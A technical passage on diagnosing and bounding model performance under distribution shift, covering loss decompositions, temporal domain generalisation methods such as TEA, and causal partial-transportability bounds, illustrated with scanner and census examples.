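If we conclude that the sources do not cover year 7, we still do not know whether the inputs changed, the relation of labels to inputs changed, or both. The remedies differ, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a rise in loss into parts that can help in choosing among them.

Let $r_S(x)$ and $r_T(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ under the source's and the target's label relations. Let $C$ be a distribution over inputs that are common in both domains. Then

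$$R_T-R_S=\underbrace{\mathbb E_C[r_S]-R_S}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_C[r_T-r_S]}_{\text{label relation}}+\underbrace{R_T-\mathbb E_C[r_T]}_{\text{inputs}} .$$

Cai and colleagues give $C$ a density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the source and target input densities. They estimate the averages over $C$ with a domain classifier. After adjusting for unequal sample sizes, they weight each source case by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source.

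Suppose half of the source images come from an old scanner and half from a standard one. Half of the target images come from the standard scanner and half from a new one.

| Scanner | Error rate on source | Error rate on target |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 5% | none |
| Standard | 15% | 25% |
| New | none | 45% |
| All images | 10% | 35% |

The shared inputs are the standard scanner's images. Of the 25-point rise in error, 5 points arise because standard images were always harder than old ones, and 10 because the relation between image and label changed on the standard scanner. The last 10 arise because the classifier errs more often on the new scanner's images than on standard ones. The method attributes these 10 points to the inputs, but nobody knows how often the classifier would have erred on the new scanner's images under the old relation. Its 45% error rate on them could come from unfamiliar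 images, changed diagnoses, or both.

If the two domains shared no scanner, $pq$ would be zero everywhere and $C$ would not exist. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state in a lemma that the average difference between the two label relations over the target's inputs is arbitrary in this case, because the source data do not determine the label relation for inputs that no source produced.

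Their own measure pairs each source input with nearby target inputs by turning one input distribution into the other with the smallest average movement, then compares the labels within each pair. It is well defined even when the source and target share no inputs, and it can be estimated from samples. If the model and the loss are Lipschitz, the rise in risk is at most one constant times the distance between the inputs plus another times the distance between the paired labels.

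The measure compares paired labels, though, which is slightly different from testing whether the labeling rule changed. Suppose every source input is 0 with label 0 and every target input is 1 with label 1. The paired labels differ by 1, so the measure indicates a label shift, although the rule "label equals input" fits both domains. If the target label were 0 instead, the measure would indicate no label shift, even if the rule had changed from "label equals input".

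Cai and colleagues tested their decomposition on census data, where they knew what had changed. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the drop to the label relation. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people who looked alike on the recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Once the model included education, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. So whether the label relation has changed depends partly on which inputs the engineers record.

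In two other cases the researchers distorted the ages in the training data. In the first, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. Most of the drop fell in the decomposition's last term, which covers inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training on new data from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the second case, young people were only overrepresented, and accuracy was 69%. More of the drop fell in the first term, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy to 80%. Reweighting could work there because the training data already contained people of every age.

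In the real datasets of *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), reweighting for a change in the inputs recovered at most 15% of the lost performance. In one case, a correction that used only six features recovered all of it. The paper concludes that a change in the inputs or the label frequencies cannot explain these losses on its own. But it also suggests that the reweighting failed because there was too little data, so a change in the inputs may still explain part of the losses. The success of the six-feature correction also does not prove that only those six features changed their relation to the label.

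### How far the target has moved

A high loss gives only a lower bound on the target's distance from the hull of the sources, and so does any other function that separates the target from the sources. An upper bound would require checking all functions, so measuring the distance is much harder than detecting that it is greater than zero.

The choice of distance can also reverse the answer. *On Balancing Bias and Variance in Unsupervised Multi-Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2022) finds the mixture of the sources' label distributions from which the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the target is smallest. It uses the fact that

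$$D(P_k\Vert P_T)\ \ge\ D(P_k\Vert M)+D(M\Vert P_T)$$

for every source $P_k$, where $M$ is that closest mixture. The closest mixture is therefore at least as near the target as the best single source. Measured in this direction, a target with one image in a thousand from the new scanner can have a divergence of only about 0.001, instead of the infinite divergence in the direction used for the usual ball.

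Neither figure predicts whether the next year will be worse. The hospital may buy more of the new scanners or send them back. Predicting this requires an assumption about how one domain leads to the next, and the source hull does not provide one.

### When the next domain is outside but predictable

The hull does not depend on the order of the sources. Suppose a quantity averages 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive years. No mixture of those years can average more than 4, so a fifth year with an average of 5 is outside the hull, even though the trend made it predictable. If the trend continues, each later year will be further outside.

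Suppose this quantity varies around each year's average with variance 1, and we predict it with a single number. Predicting 2.5 minimises the highest squared error over the four source years, 4 matches the latest year's average, and 5 continues the trend.

| Average in year 5 | Error of 2.5 | Error of 4 | Error of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (trend continues) | 7.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 (trend stops) | 3.25 | 1 | 2 |
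| 3 (trend reverses) | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |

The worst-case choice does badly when the trend continues, even though the future is then easy to predict. The extrapolated choice does best in that case but worst if the trend reverses.

Temporal domain generalisation tries to exploit such trends. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In one, a model trained on a sequence of past domains must work on the next domain, and in the other it must work at any chosen future time. Neither version allows any data from the future.

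Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, propose a method called TEA.

1. They train one base model on all the source domains.
2. Starting from it, they fine-tune on each domain in turn, from the most recent to the oldest, and limit how far the weights may move. This yields one "expert" per domain.
3. They reduce the differences between the experts and the base model to a few main directions, which turns the experts into a short path through a low-dimensional space.
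4. They extend the path to the future date with ARIMA, a standard forecasting model for time series.
5. They average the experts' weights, giving more weight to experts near the forecast position.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on satellite images and on handwritten digits that rotate further in each domain.

| Data | Training | Next domain | Average future domain | Worst future domain |
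|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | ordinary | 72.43 | 59.76 | 49.85 |
| Satellite images | TEA | 75.63 | 62.45 | 52.45 |
| Rotated digits | ordinary | 98.15 | 92.14 | 83.89 |
| Rotated digits | TEA | 98.61 | 94.47 | 88.83 |

On the digits, TEA's advantage grows from half a point in the next domain to five points in the worst one, as it should for a method that follows a trend. On the satellite images, the advantage is about three points throughout, so TEA starts higher but declines just as much. On the school portraits, TEA raised average future accuracy from 88.46% to 95.95%. DiWA, which averages models without using dates, reached 95.36%, so forecasting may have contributed little there.

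TEA can also only mix experts it already has, because its averaging weights are never negative. Suppose the experts sit at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the forecast is 5. With the simplest setting of TEA's formula, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the average position is 3.3. Other settings can bring the average closer to 4 but never to 5.

Methods that do extrapolate work well when the trend is certain. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) rotated its data by a further 18 degrees in each domain, trained on the first 15 domains and tested on the last five. On those future domains, its method was over 97% accurate on a two-class toy problem and had less than half the error of the strongest competing method on digits. The paper notes that real benchmarks typically have no known path like this rotation.

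Madaan and colleagues tried to extrapolate by moving a model's weights further along their latest change, but on real data this did worse than the latest model itself. To see why, they used future data, which would be unavailable in practice, to find the best step size for news summarization. The best step was often shorter than the last observed change and sometimes negative, meaning it would have been better to move the weights backwards. They conclude that without strong assumptions about how data evolve, the future can be arbitrarily different. TEA was compared with nine other methods, but not with simply using the most recent model, so its results don't show whether it would do better than that.

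When the sources do not cover the target, every method in this field relies on an assumption about how domains change. TEA assumes that they shift smoothly, with moderate differences between neighbouring domains. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that patterns in past domains persist into the near future. It also warns that a model can follow the wrong pattern. In one set of traffic-camera images, most pictures with vehicles were taken by day, so an earlier method learned to rely on the light. The paper's own method tries to separate such coincidences from the factors that determine the label, including factors that change over time.

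*Continuous Domain Generalization* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes each domain by several measured quantities rather than by its position in time. For satellite images, these include climate and level of development. The paper assumes that small changes in these quantities produce small changes in the relation between input and label. A future year can then lie between domains already seen if its climate and level of development do. But the measurements may be noisy or incomplete, and an unmeasured cause can still move the data outside the range those domains cover.

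### Bounds from causal assumptions

Engineers can state which causal mechanisms might have changed and work out how high the loss could get, instead of assuming that a trend continues. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, draw a diagram of which variables influence which, and mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between a source and the target. They look for the highest target risk among all causal models that fit both the source data and the diagram.

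For variables with few possible values, this is a finite search. If a yes-or-no input influences a yes-or-no label, there are only four rules: always yes, always no, copy the input, or reverse it. The unknowns are the probabilities of these rules and how they depend on the input. The target must share the source's probabilities where the diagram has no mark, and its probabilities are unconstrained elsewhere. For larger problems, the researchers use neural networks and gradient-based search.

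One example has ten yes-or-no causes $C$. The label $Y$ depends on whether an odd number of them are present, and a hidden factor flips the label in 20% of cases. A variable $W$ measures the hidden factor with an error rate of 1% in the first source, 2% in the second and 50% in the target. In every domain, a variable $Z$ equals $Y$ in 90% of cases and $W$ in the rest. Each cause is present in 10% of cases in one source, 50% in the other and 70% in the target, so the target is outside the hull.

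The table shows the error rates that follow from these definitions. The paper's table differs by a point or two. The last column is the highest error rate possible under the diagram if the mechanisms of $C$ and $W$ may change in any way.

| Classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target | Highest possible on a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ and $W$ | 1% | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| $C$ only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
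| $Z$ only | 4.5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The first classifier is the best on both sources but has no useful guarantee, because $W$ could become the opposite of $Y$. The shift does not affect the second, so its loss curve would stay flat even though the sources do not cover the target. The third errs only when $Z$ copies $W$ and $W$ differs from $Y$. Since $Z$ copies $W$ in 10% of cases, the third classifier's error rate cannot exceed 10%, whatever happens to the other variables. Its highest source risk, 5%, would not have been a valid upper bound on its target risk.

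These bounds depend on engineers marking every mechanism that has changed in the diagram. If they miss one, the true risk can exceed the bound, and source data alone cannot reveal the mistake. If they mark every mechanism, changed or not, the bound may be 100%. More source data does not close the gap between the bound and the true risk, because the gap comes from mechanisms that are absent from the sources. For example, a new scanner changes the step that turns a patient into an image, so the diagram has to mark that step. A classifier that uses only the image may then have no guarantee until somebody labels images from the new scanner.
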